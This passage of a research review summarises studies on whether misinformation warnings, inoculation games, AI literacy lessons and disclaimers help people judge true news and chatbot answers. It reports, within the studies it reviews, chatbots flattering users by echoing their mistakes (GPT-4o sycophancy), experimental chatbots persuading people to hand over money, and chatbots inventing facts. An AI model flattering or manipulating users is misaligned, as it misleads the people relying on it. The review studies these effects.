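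The students still let their confidence guide whether they checked a claim. After each item, they chose whether to receive a fact-checking article about it later, and the more confident they were, the less often they wanted one. The effect was stronger for items they had judged false, where the odds of asking for the article were about six times higher at the lowest confidence than at the highest, compared with about 2.6 times for items they had judged true. The students also tended to dismiss items that were vague or likely to divide opinion, although the false items were not clearly vaguer or more divisive than the true ones. People who confidently reject a true but odd-sounding claim may therefore be especially unlikely to look for the evidence that would correct them.

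## Do warnings about fake news and AI fakes lower belief in true news?

Warnings about misinformation often make people believe true news slightly less, and a short video about AI fakes may have the same effect. Belief in false news usually falls too, sometimes by more than belief in true news, so some of these messages still improve people's judgment overall. "Watch out for fakes" is milder advice than "if it feels odd, it is false", but it can also make people doubt everything.

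### Why a warning might spread doubt

Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014, holds that people normally accept what others tell them without considering whether it is true. They think about deception only when something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a clash with known facts, or a tip-off from somebody else. Tulin and colleagues cite evidence that people spontaneously question what they hear less than 10% of the time.

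This default works well when most statements are true, but it makes people easy to fool. In *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect* (2023), van der Meer and colleagues describe a review of lie-detection experiments in which people accepted 61% of true statements and spotted 47% of lies, so they believed the other 53%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.20, which means people were poor at telling truths from lies, and a c of about −0.18, which means they leaned toward belief.

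Warning people that fakes are common without explaining how to recognize them gives them a reason to be more suspicious but doesn't help them tell which items are fake. We would therefore expect a shift in response bias and no gain in discrimination.

This effect is hard to test with news because studies usually ask people whether a headline is true or false, and that question itself makes them suspicious. People in the control group are therefore already wary, which leaves less room for a warning to lower trust. The same warning might have a larger effect on someone scrolling through a news feed, or no effect if they have forgotten it by then.

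### People already doubt true news

*Spotting False News and Doubting True News*, a meta-analysis of 67 papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people in news experiments tend to err on the side of doubt. They rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of 303 results. But in 203 results, they made more errors on true news than on false news, usually only slightly more. Pfänder and Altay (2025) give these figures in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*.

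This is compatible with truth-default theory, which describes people who haven't been prompted to look for lies. Participants in these experiments know that some headlines may be fake. The false headlines also came mostly from fact-checkers' files, and people may find subtler falsehoods harder to reject. Still, people who see a warning in a similar experiment probably start out somewhat too skeptical, and the warning makes them more so.

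### What general warnings do

Van der Meer and colleagues had 1,305 Americans read one of several texts, then rate the credibility of four true headlines from 0 to 100. People who had read a warning that misinformation is everywhere gave lower ratings than a control group, which had read about the restoration of a painting. People who had read a piece of misinformation also gave lower ratings, but when a fact-check followed it, ratings were about the same as the control group's.

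The researchers left out false headlines because most of the news people see is true and because a fake might have made participants suspicious of the other headlines. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether the warning made people doubt true news, but it can't show whether the warning also helped them reject fakes.

In a larger experiment in 2022, researchers showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two Facebook-style posts containing one of six kinds of message. Participants then rated three true statements and two false ones on a four-point scale. Among the Americans, the effects differed from message to message.

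| Message | Change in belief in false statements | Change in belief in true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that stresses who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check that stresses the claim itself | −0.37 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting misinformation | −0.14 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No clear change | −0.10 |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
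| The same coverage, with a note that misinformation is rare | −0.27 | −0.13 |

Ordinary news coverage of misinformation, the message most like a general warning, lowered belief in true and false statements by almost the same amount. Only the two fact-checks clearly widened the gap between belief in true statements and belief in false ones. The two versions of each message rarely differed by more than chance would explain, so "no clear change" does not mean a message was harmless.

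In Poland, four of the six messages lowered belief in true statements, and ordinary coverage of misinformation narrowed the gap between belief in true and false statements. In Hong Kong, none of the messages had a clear effect. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, all of the effects, good and bad, had disappeared. One warning probably does little lasting damage, but the effects may never wear off for people who hear such warnings every week.

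Adding advice to a warning doesn't necessarily stop it from lowering belief in true news. Hameleers (2023), in *The (Un)Intended Consequences of Emphasizing the Threats of Mis- and Disinformation*, tested a warning with three tips: check the source, look for facts, and look for logical arguments. The tips resemble those that Dobber and colleagues compared with their rhyme. The 377 participants, from the United States and the Netherlands, then each read one true or false article about immigration and rated its credibility from 1 to 7.

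Among Americans, the message lowered the average rating of the true article from 4.33 to 3.87, while the rating of the false one barely changed (3.50 to 3.47), so the gap between them shrank by about half. In the Netherlands there were no reliable differences, and people who had not seen the message found the false article slightly more credible than the true one. Each American group had only about 47 people, and the study used only one article of each kind, so the result may depend heavily on those particular articles.

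### A two-minute video about AI fakes

Tulin and colleagues tested a warning specifically about AI. In November 2023 they recruited 897 Canadian adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender and education. One group watched a video, just over two minutes long, on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to fabricate news. Its example was a fake story, with a realistic picture, that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. A second group watched a similar video about using the same tools to make art, with a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes as examples. The control group watched no video.

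Everyone then saw eight news items, each with a headline and an image, and said whether each event had ever happened. Four items were real, and four were false ones that the researchers had made with AI. Asking about the event was sensible because an AI image can illustrate a real event.

People who had watched the disinformation video had 16% higher odds than the control group of saying that an event had not happened (an odds ratio of 1.16). If the control group had rejected half the items, the video group would have rejected about 54%. That is roughly one extra rejection for every three people across all eight items. The increase was about the same for real and false news.

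| Group | Discrimination (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Art video | 0.52 as printed, probably about 0.20 | −0.19 |
| Disinformation video | 0.14 | −0.22 |

(In this experiment, a negative c means a lean toward "fake".)

The 0.52 in the published table is almost certainly a misprint, because it lies outside its own 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.38. The midpoint of that interval is about 0.20, which fits the whole-sample average of 0.15. The three groups did not differ reliably in discrimination (p = 0.727).

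The groups did not differ reliably in response bias either (p = 0.117), so the evidence for extra suspicion is weaker than the odds ratio suggests. The bias test used one score per person, while the odds ratio came from an analysis of more than 7,000 answers that seems to have treated each person's eight answers as independent. This counts one very suspicious person as eight pieces of evidence, so a chance difference between groups can look more reliable than it is. The video probably did make people a little more suspicious, but another experiment would need to confirm it.

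It is also unclear whether the frightening example mattered. The art video group, with an odds ratio of 1.11, did not differ clearly from the control group or the disinformation group. Perhaps just seeing what image generators can do makes people warier, but participants' comments suggest otherwise. Most people who saw the disinformation video said they felt scared and did not know "what to believe anymore", while most who saw the art video said it prompted no thoughts or did not worry them.

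We shouldn't conclude that teaching people about AI fakes is useless. The video gave no advice on how to recognize a fake, so there was little reason for people to get better at telling real from fake. The task was also very hard. At a d′ of 0.15, a person with no bias toward answering "real" or "fake" would be right about 53% of the time.

Familiarity with generative AI was linked to a bigger difference than the video was. People who said they were unfamiliar with the technology had 33% higher odds of calling an item fake, whether or not it was real. They may differ from other people in many other ways, so this does not show that learning about AI makes people less suspicious.

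### AI labels and convenient denials

A label on a single headline can also make people doubt it. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that American and British participants believed headlines less when they were labeled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or written by a human. Labeling a headline "false" lowered belief about three times as much. Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision.

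Labeling a headline as AI-generated helps readers judge whether it is true only if AI headlines are wrong more or less often than others. If a newspaper uses AI to shorten an accurate story, disclosing this may reduce readers' trust. Tulin and colleagues note that the European Union and China have both written disclosure rules for AI content, so this problem could become common.

The same doubt feeds the liar's dividend, which politicians collect when they dismiss real evidence as fake. Suppose a recording shows a politician taking a bribe, and the politician calls it a deepfake. The denial is weak evidence, because a guilty politician would probably say the same thing. If politicians deny every fake recording and 80% of real ones, then a viewer should update as follows:

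$$\text{odds it is real after the denial} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{0.80}{1.00}$$

A viewer who was 95% sure that the recording was real should be about 94% sure after the politician's denial. But if repeated warnings have convinced a viewer that half of such recordings are fakes, that viewer starts at 50% and ends at 44%. These figures are invented, but they show why the denial has little effect by itself. Most of the difference between the two viewers comes from what they believed about fakes before the politician spoke.

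In an experiment by Van Duyn and Collier (2019), which both Hameleers and van der Meer's team cite, politicians' talk of fake news lowered people's trust in the media and made them worse at identifying real news. The experiment concerned fake news in general, however, so it doesn't show whether voters believe a politician who denies that a particular recording is real.

### Do games that teach the tricks do better?

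If warnings fail because they don't teach people what to look for, lessons in how misinformation works should do better. This is the idea behind inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. He thought that hearing a weakened form of a misleading argument could prepare people to resist the full version, just as a vaccine made from a weakened virus prepares the body for the real one. Researchers call this "prebunking" when it is done before people encounter a falsehood.

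The best-known examples are two free browser games. In *Bad News*, players try to attract followers by spreading fake news with six techniques, such as impersonating people and stirring up outrage. The game takes about 15 minutes, and more than a million people have played it. *Go Viral!* takes about five minutes and covers misinformation about COVID-19. The UK Cabinet Office and the World Health Organization have supported it.

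Early studies found that players rated fake news as less reliable afterward. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed the data from five of these papers, as Higham and colleagues did for a single *Bad News* experiment. They again measured discrimination with AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). For response bias they used this formula, where H and F are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate (the shares of true and false news that people accept):

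$$B''_D = \frac{(1-H)(1-F) - HF}{(1-H)(1-F) + HF}$$

The response bias measure B″D runs from −1 for someone who accepts everything to +1 for someone who rejects everything. If a person's acceptance of correct answers fell from 90% to 75%, and of wrong answers from 50% to 30%, their score would rise from −0.80 to −0.125.

| Game and number of players | AUC before | AUC after | Response bias before | Response bias after |
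|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| *Bad News*, 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| *Bad News*, 54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| *Go Viral!*, 1,771 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| *Go Viral!*, 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

(Where players took several tests after the game, "after" is the average.)

Players in all six groups became clearly more reluctant to believe news. Their discrimination, or ability to tell true news from false, hardly changed in most groups. It rose in the smaller *Go Viral!* group, but it also rose from 0.84 to 0.86 among people who had not played the game, so part of the gain may have come from taking the test again.

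The largest group also improved, but its headlines were a poor test. The researchers had invented the fake ones, while the true ones were major news stories that many players already knew. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) point out in *Re-examining the bad news game* that ratings of the true headlines were already close to the maximum before the game. A game is unlikely to make people doubt an event they know happened, even if it would make them doubt less familiar true news.

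The most impressive result for *Bad News* came from India, where discrimination between true and false headlines rose by almost half a standard deviation among 1,002 adults. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants and reversed the order of the sets for about half of them. Neither discrimination nor response bias changed reliably. Their study could have missed a benefit smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations, and each test contained only two true headlines.

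### Two large reviews disagree

Supporters of inoculation have since published a much larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more skeptical of news in general.

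All 33 experiments came from the researchers' own group, as the psychologist Tom Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation*. If the experiments share a flaw, adding more of them doesn't remove it. For example, if the fake headlines exaggerate the tricks that the games teach, players would do better on the test without getting much better at spotting ordinary misinformation, which may not use those tricks. Stafford has no evidence of such a flaw, and says the analysis moved him back toward thinking that inoculation works.

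He also cites the three-country experiment as independent support for the critics. This overstates the evidence, because the experiment didn't test an inoculation game and compared average ratings, which mix people's ability to tell true news from false with their general tendency to rate news as true or false.

A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reached the opposite conclusion from Simchon and colleagues. It pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter but did not improve discrimination. Paying people for correct answers improved discrimination without making them stricter.

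This is weak evidence about inoculation. According to the supplement to *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions*, only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis received inoculation, compared with 5,015 who received media literacy training. The researchers also lost about 28% of participants, at least partly because they could not convert answers at the midpoint of a scale into "true" or "false".

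Pfänder and Altay have begun a separate analysis of messages against misinformation. It includes 13 experiments so far, and they say it is not yet clear whether such messages help people tell true news from false or just make them more skeptical.

Inoculation probably helps a little with the kinds of falsehood it covers, but its effect on everything else is uncertain. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports that a lesson about accuracy made people slightly better at judging false arguments for delaying climate action, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The lesson made no meaningful difference to how they judged true statements, or false ones that supported action.

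### When is the extra doubt worth it?

Lower belief in true news can be acceptable if belief in false news falls by more. Guess and colleagues (2020) tested tips for spotting false news in the United States and India. According to Tulin and colleagues, people believed both kinds of news less, but the drop was larger for false news. Guess and colleagues counted this as a success, but Tulin and colleagues worry that doing so could add to distrust of journalism.

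Who is right depends partly on how much of the news is false. In the three-country experiment, the fact-check that stressed who made the claim lowered Americans' belief in false statements about three times as much as their belief in true ones. If half of what people read were false, the benefit would outweigh the harm. If only 5% were false, each false belief would have to do nearly six times as much harm as each rejected truth for the fact-check to be worthwhile. For ordinary coverage of misinformation, it would have to do about 17 times as much. Hameleers cites an estimate of less than 2% for the United States, which would raise both figures. These figures are rough because a change on a rating scale doesn't directly measure a change in how many statements people accept.

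Rejecting true claims can be dangerous, as can believing false ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham compare the false claim that 5G phone masts cause COVID-19 with the true claim that vaccines protect against it. Belief in the 5G claim led some people to vandalize masts, while rejecting the vaccine claim leads people to refuse vaccination. A warning that made people doubt both claims equally could easily do more harm than good.

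The harm from doubting a true story also depends on what people do next. Those who look for another source lose a few minutes, while those who dismiss the story lose the information. A bank that warns customers as they are about to pay a stranger reaches them when fraud is relatively likely, and a customer who calls the bank to check loses little if the payment was genuine. A television report saying that any video could be fake reaches millions of people who are mostly watching real ones, and few of them will check.

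## Do AI literacy lessons help people catch chatbot errors?

AI literacy lessons can change how people use chatbots, but there is little evidence that short lessons help people catch errors. In the most direct test, students who read a lesson about ChatGPT rejected more of its correct answers but did not clearly accept fewer of its wrong ones. A longer workshop that included practice had better results, but it mainly taught students to notice bad questions, not wrong answers.

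In principle, a lesson should help more than a warning because it can explain which tasks chatbots get wrong and how to check an answer. It could therefore improve people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones (d′), not just make them warier.

### A four-minute lesson about ChatGPT

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a written lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. Nineteen students read the full lesson, which took them 4.3 minutes on average. The other 17 read only its introduction, which described ChatGPT and its strengths.

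The lesson explained that ChatGPT writes by predicting the next word, and gave advice on wording prompts. It included screenshots of ChatGPT's mistakes, such as describing an Estonian statesman as a wrestler. It warned that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong, and advised students to ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning, and check facts elsewhere.

Everyone then tried eight math puzzles from a competition for seventh and eighth graders. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of an answer by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Students decided whether to use the answer, and those who declined chose from four other options. The researchers left GPT-4o's answer off that list so that students couldn't decline it automatically and then pick it anyway.

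| | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Correct answers rejected (under-reliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.51 | −0.15 |

(The last two rows apply the standard formulas to the group averages. A negative c means a lean toward accepting.)

The small difference in over-reliance could easily be due to chance, while the increase in under-reliance was statistically significant (p = 0.025). Some of the wrong answers had obvious flaws. In a puzzle about weighing objects, ChatGPT's working included an object that weighed −200 grams, yet 19 of the 36 students accepted its answer.

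Rejecting a wrong answer did not help much either. Students rejected wrong answers 69 times and then found the right answer 22 times, or 32%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Many of them could not solve the puzzle themselves, which must have made it hard to tell whether ChatGPT had solved it.

### Worse judges or just warier?

The fall in d′ from 0.73 to 0.37 could easily be chance. Each group had fewer than 20 students, and each student judged only eight answers. If we treat every answer as independent, the difference of 0.36 has a standard error of about 0.31. The change in c is also 0.36, but its standard error is only about half as large. The results roughly fit blanket distrust, with reasonable evidence that the lesson made students more reluctant to accept answers and only weak evidence that it made them worse at telling right answers from wrong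 ones.

It remains quite possible that a general aversion to ChatGPT explains Puppart and Aru's result. They doubt this because an aversion should have reduced over-reliance too, but over-reliance did fall by 7 percentage points. Given the small sample, the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13.

The lesson gave students some reason to distrust all eight answers. One of its screenshots showed ChatGPT failing a puzzle from the same competition archive. Students also learned that ChatGPT can explain quantum physics and then fail at simple logic, which makes its errors sound unpredictable and leaves anyone who believes it with no way to choose which answers to doubt. They couldn't use much of the practical advice in the test, such as asking the same question again, because they saw the answers only as screenshots.

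Some students may instead have declined correct answers because they wanted to solve the puzzles alone. The lesson ended by reminding them that ChatGPT is "a tool, not a replacement for thinking", which a diligent student might have taken as encouragement to do so. The researchers also excluded five students who read the lesson in under 30 seconds but don't mention a similar rule for the short introduction, so the lesson group may have been left with more diligent students.

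Students who took longer to decide tended to reject more of ChatGPT's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Time spent on wrong answers had a correlation of −0.41 with accepting them, and time spent on correct answers had a correlation of 0.35 with rejecting them. Perhaps the slower students were solving the puzzles themselves and trusted their own results over ChatGPT's, even when those results were wrong. Students took about 1.6 minutes per decision whether or not they had the lesson.

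Half of the answers in the study were wrong, which makes the lesson look less harmful than it might be in ordinary use. If ChatGPT were right 90% of the time and students behaved as they did in the study, those who read only the introduction would misjudge about 23 answers in 100, while those who read the full lesson would misjudge about 38. Current chatbots rarely fail at puzzles for 13-year-olds, so a lesson that teaches students to distrust them on such puzzles would also be out of date.

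### A workshop with practice

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students aged 13 to 15 learned how chatbots produce text and why a fluent answer may be wrong, then practiced in small groups. Each group got a goal and a draft prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, and judged the answer. If necessary, they then revised the prompt or asked a follow-up question.

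Two days later, 116 students, of whom 76 had attended and 40 had not, used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the students did not know that half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
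| Average d′ for telling the prompts apart | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Average final score out of 20 | 10.29 | 11.38 |

This result is much more encouraging than the Estonian one. Workshop students were clearly less willing to accept incomplete prompts, but not clearly less willing to accept complete ones. However, the difference in d′, which measures how well students told the two apart, was not statistically significant (p = 0.150), so they may just have become choosier about prompts in general.

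Students who had missed the workshop scored about 4 points lower when they replaced a complete prompt with their own than when they accepted it. Workshop students showed no such drop. Their follow-up questions were also associated with better final answers, which was not true in the other group. The workshop seems to have helped students act on their doubts in useful ways.

Noticing a bad prompt is different from noticing a false answer, though. An incomplete prompt tends to produce a vague or generic answer, whereas DeepSeek invented Adam Kalai's birthday in reply to a clear question. Students also judged whether the chatbot's answers were correct. The workshop group's judgments depended more on whether the prompt was complete, so they probably noticed more of the poor answers. But those answers came from incomplete prompts, and nobody tested whether the students could spot false answers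 that were stated confidently.

The comparison is also weaker than a randomized experiment. The school's timetable determined which classes attended, and the analysis did not adjust for differences between classes, such as one having a better science teacher. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test.

### Teaching people when to doubt

People can avoid some chatbot errors without having to spot them if they don't ask questions where errors are likely or dangerous. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* reports a randomized trial of this approach with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and had no university education. One group watched a short animation, another saw a set of images, and a control group saw neither.

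Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT health questions. For riskier questions, which would normally need a clinician's interpretation, the average rating was 3.12 out of 5 in the control group, 2.69 with the images and 2.42 with the animation. The groups did not differ on lower-risk questions. The materials seem to have made people more selective, even though they also lowered general trust in ChatGPT.

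These are intentions, and the trial did not test whether people could recognize a wrong answer. Whether asking fewer risky questions is good for them depends on what they do instead. Calling a doctor is probably better than asking ChatGPT, but ignoring a symptom may be worse.

Two earlier experiments, which Puppart and Aru contrast with their own, measured reliance more directly. Chiang and Yin (2021) gave people a short text explaining that an AI system performs worse on data unlike the data it learned from, and over-reliance fell. Morrill and Noetel (2023) tested a five-minute AI literacy text, which reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. A good lesson should reduce both, which blanket distrust of AI can't do.

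A lesson can also make people rely on AI more. In an experiment by Pinski and colleagues (2023), people who read about how AI works let it make 14.1 percentage points more of their decisions, according to the registered plan for a later study of AI literacy. This was probably sensible, because the AI generally improved their results. But they also said they were less likely to use AI in the future, so even a helpful lesson may discourage some people from using it.

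### Training against persuasion and flattery

Chatbots can also mislead people by persuading them. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a game called LLMimic, in which the player acts as a language model being trained. Players predict the next word, imitate sample answers, and choose the responses that a scoring system rates highly. They also write persuasive messages and see how a model can use emotional appeals. The game takes about 15 minutes and works much like *Bad News*.

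The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to play the game or watch a video on the history of AI. Participants then used one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, another tried to get money for no stated reason, and the third recommended hotels, some of which it promoted as "featured". No real money was exchanged.

Players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. If half of an untrained group were persuaded, about 37% of a trained group would be. The evidence is borderline (p = 0.045), and the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from about 4% to 65%.

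Persuasion fell in all three scenarios, though ideally training would make people refuse the scam but still consider the charity's request on its merits. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may make people resist honest persuasion as well as manipulation. They find it somewhat hopeful that, among people who agreed to pay, players gave more than non-players to the charity ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the scammer ($43.18 against $60.82). This is weak evidence, because it leaves out everyone who refused, and the game may have changed who agreed to pay.

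It is also unclear why the game worked. Players rated their own AI literacy higher afterward, but people who rated themselves higher were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups.

Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, asked 60 adults to rank items by their importance in imaginary survival situations, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o, and then submit a final version. People whose first rankings were worse got worse advice, because GPT-4o tended to repeat their mistakes. Asking a chatbot to review your answer is therefore not an independent check.

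Halfway through the experiment, everyone watched a video about AI and sycophancy. One group then got general advice on writing prompts. The other learned specific ways to resist sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism. After the specific training, GPT-4o was less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the user had. But it repeated just as many of the users' wrong items, and the users' final rankings were no more accurate. Since both groups had some training, the experiment can't show whether either lesson was better than none.

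### Why do the results differ?

Length may be part of the explanation, since the French workshop lasted two hours and the Estonian students read for four minutes. It can't be all of it, because the text Morrill and Noetel tested took only five minutes and reduced both kinds of error.

Practice may matter more. The French students repeatedly predicted what a prompt would produce and then saw the result, which resembles the feedback that helped Czech readers learn to recognize AI text. The Estonian students saw examples of errors but never had to find one. What people practice matters too. LLMimic players practiced persuading but did not practice telling fair requests from unfair ones, and they became harder to persuade in general.

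Some lessons also teach people when to be careful. The health materials advised care with riskier questions, and Chiang and Yin's text advised it with unfamiliar data. Unlike a general explanation of why ChatGPT makes mistakes, this advice gives people a reason to doubt some answers more than others.

Knowing about AI is also no substitute for knowing the subject. According to the same registered plan, a second study by Chiang and Yin, from 2022, found that a tutorial could reduce over-reliance when people could do better than the AI. The Estonian students usually failed to solve the puzzles that ChatGPT got wrong. A better lesson on language models would not have taught them to solve those puzzles, but learning to check an answer by putting it back into the puzzle might have helped.

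The studies also measured different things. The health trial counted declining to ask a chatbot about chest pain as a success, but it couldn't detect people rejecting good answers. The Estonian experiment looks worse than the others partly because it counted both accepting wrong answers and rejecting good ones. Some of the more favorable results might look less impressive if those studies had also counted both errors.

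Finally, the Estonian experiment was too small to find a modest benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly this many people:

$$\text{people per group} \approx \frac{15.7}{(\text{difference in standard deviations})^2}$$

The observed fall in over-reliance was 0.25 standard deviations, and a study would need about 250 students in each group to reliably detect an effect that small. With 18 per group, the lesson would have had to reduce over-reliance by about 27 percentage points. Puppart and Aru call for larger studies but suspect that the effect would not be large. They may be right, but their study is too small to show it. Significant effects in studies this small also tend to be overestimated, so the true rise in under-reliance is probably less than 18 points.

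### Do people who know more about AI judge it better?

Surveys and experiments can also compare people who already differ in AI literacy. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?* (Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues, 2025) did this with programmers. Under its registered plan, participants do three tasks in which they write code, see a version by the AI assistant GitHub Copilot, and can then revise their own. In the second task, some participants get bad advice that refers to columns missing from the data file. Copilot made up these columns because it had no access to the file, which the programmers could see and use to catch the mistake.

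Programmers with higher AI literacy took less advice, especially bad advice, though they took less good advice too. They seem to have been both better at recognizing bad advice and somewhat more reluctant to take any. The effect may be small. According to a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, advice-taking among 542 programmers fell by 3.5% for each standard deviation increase in AI literacy. The researchers measured literacy but did not teach it, so other differences between the programmers could also be responsible.

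People who know less about AI are generally more eager to use it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports this pattern in data from 27 countries and in six further studies, most of which tested people's knowledge with a quiz. Undergraduates who knew less about AI, for example, were more willing to use it for their assignments. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 executives at an insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all chose those with higher AI literacy.

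The researchers think this is because AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. They might think a program needs a sense of humor to predict whether a joke is funny, and feel awe when it succeeds. People who know that the program matches patterns are less impressed. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as calculation, people who knew more about AI were keener on it.

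Stephen Downes, who writes about online education, objects that the results depend on how researchers define AI literacy. If they include skepticism, literate people will be more skeptical by definition. This is a fair worry about the field, but it applies less to a quiz on facts. Tully and colleagues also found that people with higher scores rated AI as more capable and feared it less, which doesn't sound like general skepticism.

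Their result suggests that lessons could make people less enthusiastic about AI, which isn't the same as making them better at judging its answers. A person who finds chatbots dull may still copy out the first answer to save time.

AI-literate people may even be worse at judging their own work with AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. On average, they scored 3 points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by 4 points. People with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people found the same pattern.

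The researchers promised extra pay for accurate estimates, so a lack of motivation probably doesn't explain the errors. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, most people asked ChatGPT only once per problem, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. That gave them little information about whether the answer was right.

AI literacy may not have caused the overconfidence. The article describes the overconfident users as people who considered themselves AI-literate, and anyone who tends to rate themselves highly will do so on both AI skills and test performance. In the French study, students' ratings of their familiarity with ChatGPT and their attitudes toward it had almost no relationship with their performance on the science problems (a correlation of 0.01).

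## Do disclaimers and calls for skepticism help people catch AI errors?

Most people who use a chatbot never take a lesson on how it works, but they usually see a disclaimer, such as a line under the text box saying that the AI can make mistakes. Disclaimers sometimes make people follow wrong advice less often, but there is much less evidence that they help people tell wrong advice from correct advice. A fuller instruction to stay skeptical didn't help in a careful test.

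### An instruction to stay skeptical

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau tested an instruction close to "trust your gut". They ran four experiments, with 61 people in a laboratory and 70 online. Some participants sorted abstract shapes into two types, while others judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real photographs or AI-generated. Everyone did the task once alone and once with made-up AI advice.

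The advice was about 90% correct at first, fell to 75%, 60% and then 45% over three blocks of 24 images, and returned to 90%. The researchers told everyone that the AI had done very well in a test but could still make errors. They told one group simply to use its advice. They told the other group that some errors would be obvious to humans, that human intuition was useful for spotting the rest, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

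| Change in d′ compared with working alone | Told to use the advice | Told to stay skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | +0.89 | +0.85 |
| Correct advice | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| Wrong advice | −0.68 | −0.64 |

The group told to be skeptical gained slightly less from correct advice, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They also lost slightly less from wrong advice, but that difference could easily be chance. Overall, the instruction led to roughly one extra mistake per 216 images. It had no visible effect on how often people accepted the advice. The acceptance data were about 14 times more likely if the instruction made no difference than if it made one.

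The paper's abstract says the instruction worsened performance, but its discussion says performance did not change, apart from a small tendency to get worse. The discussion fits the data better, because the plausible ranges for the two groups overlap heavily. Results also varied across the four experiments. The instruction seemed to help people who sorted shapes in the laboratory, but people who sorted the same shapes online did worse with it.

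The result may be weak partly because both groups knew the AI could make mistakes, so the experiment compared a strong warning with a mild one. Participants told to be skeptical also read that instruction only once, before a long series of images. And the instruction could work only if people's intuition was informative. In a pilot study, some people found the faces very hard to judge, so their gut feelings would have been little help in judging whether the AI was wrong.

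Participants' trust ratings were a poor guide to their behavior. When the advice was at its worst, d′ fell from about 2.0 to 1.35 in both groups, equivalent to a drop from 84% correct to 75% for a person with no bias toward either answer. Their rated trust in the AI also fell, and it stayed low after the advice improved. Yet their performance with the AI returned to its starting level, which suggests that they were using it as much as before.

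### Telling people how often the AI is wrong

Warnings looked more useful in three experiments. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to imagine they were doctors diagnosing an invented disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which color was more common. An imaginary AI labeled 60 samples as positive or negative and got ten wrong, all with the same 60/40 color split. People then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

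In the first experiment, one group of students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. The other two experiments used a more general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased.

| Experiment | Message | Errors on the misleading samples, AI on | Errors on similar samples, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
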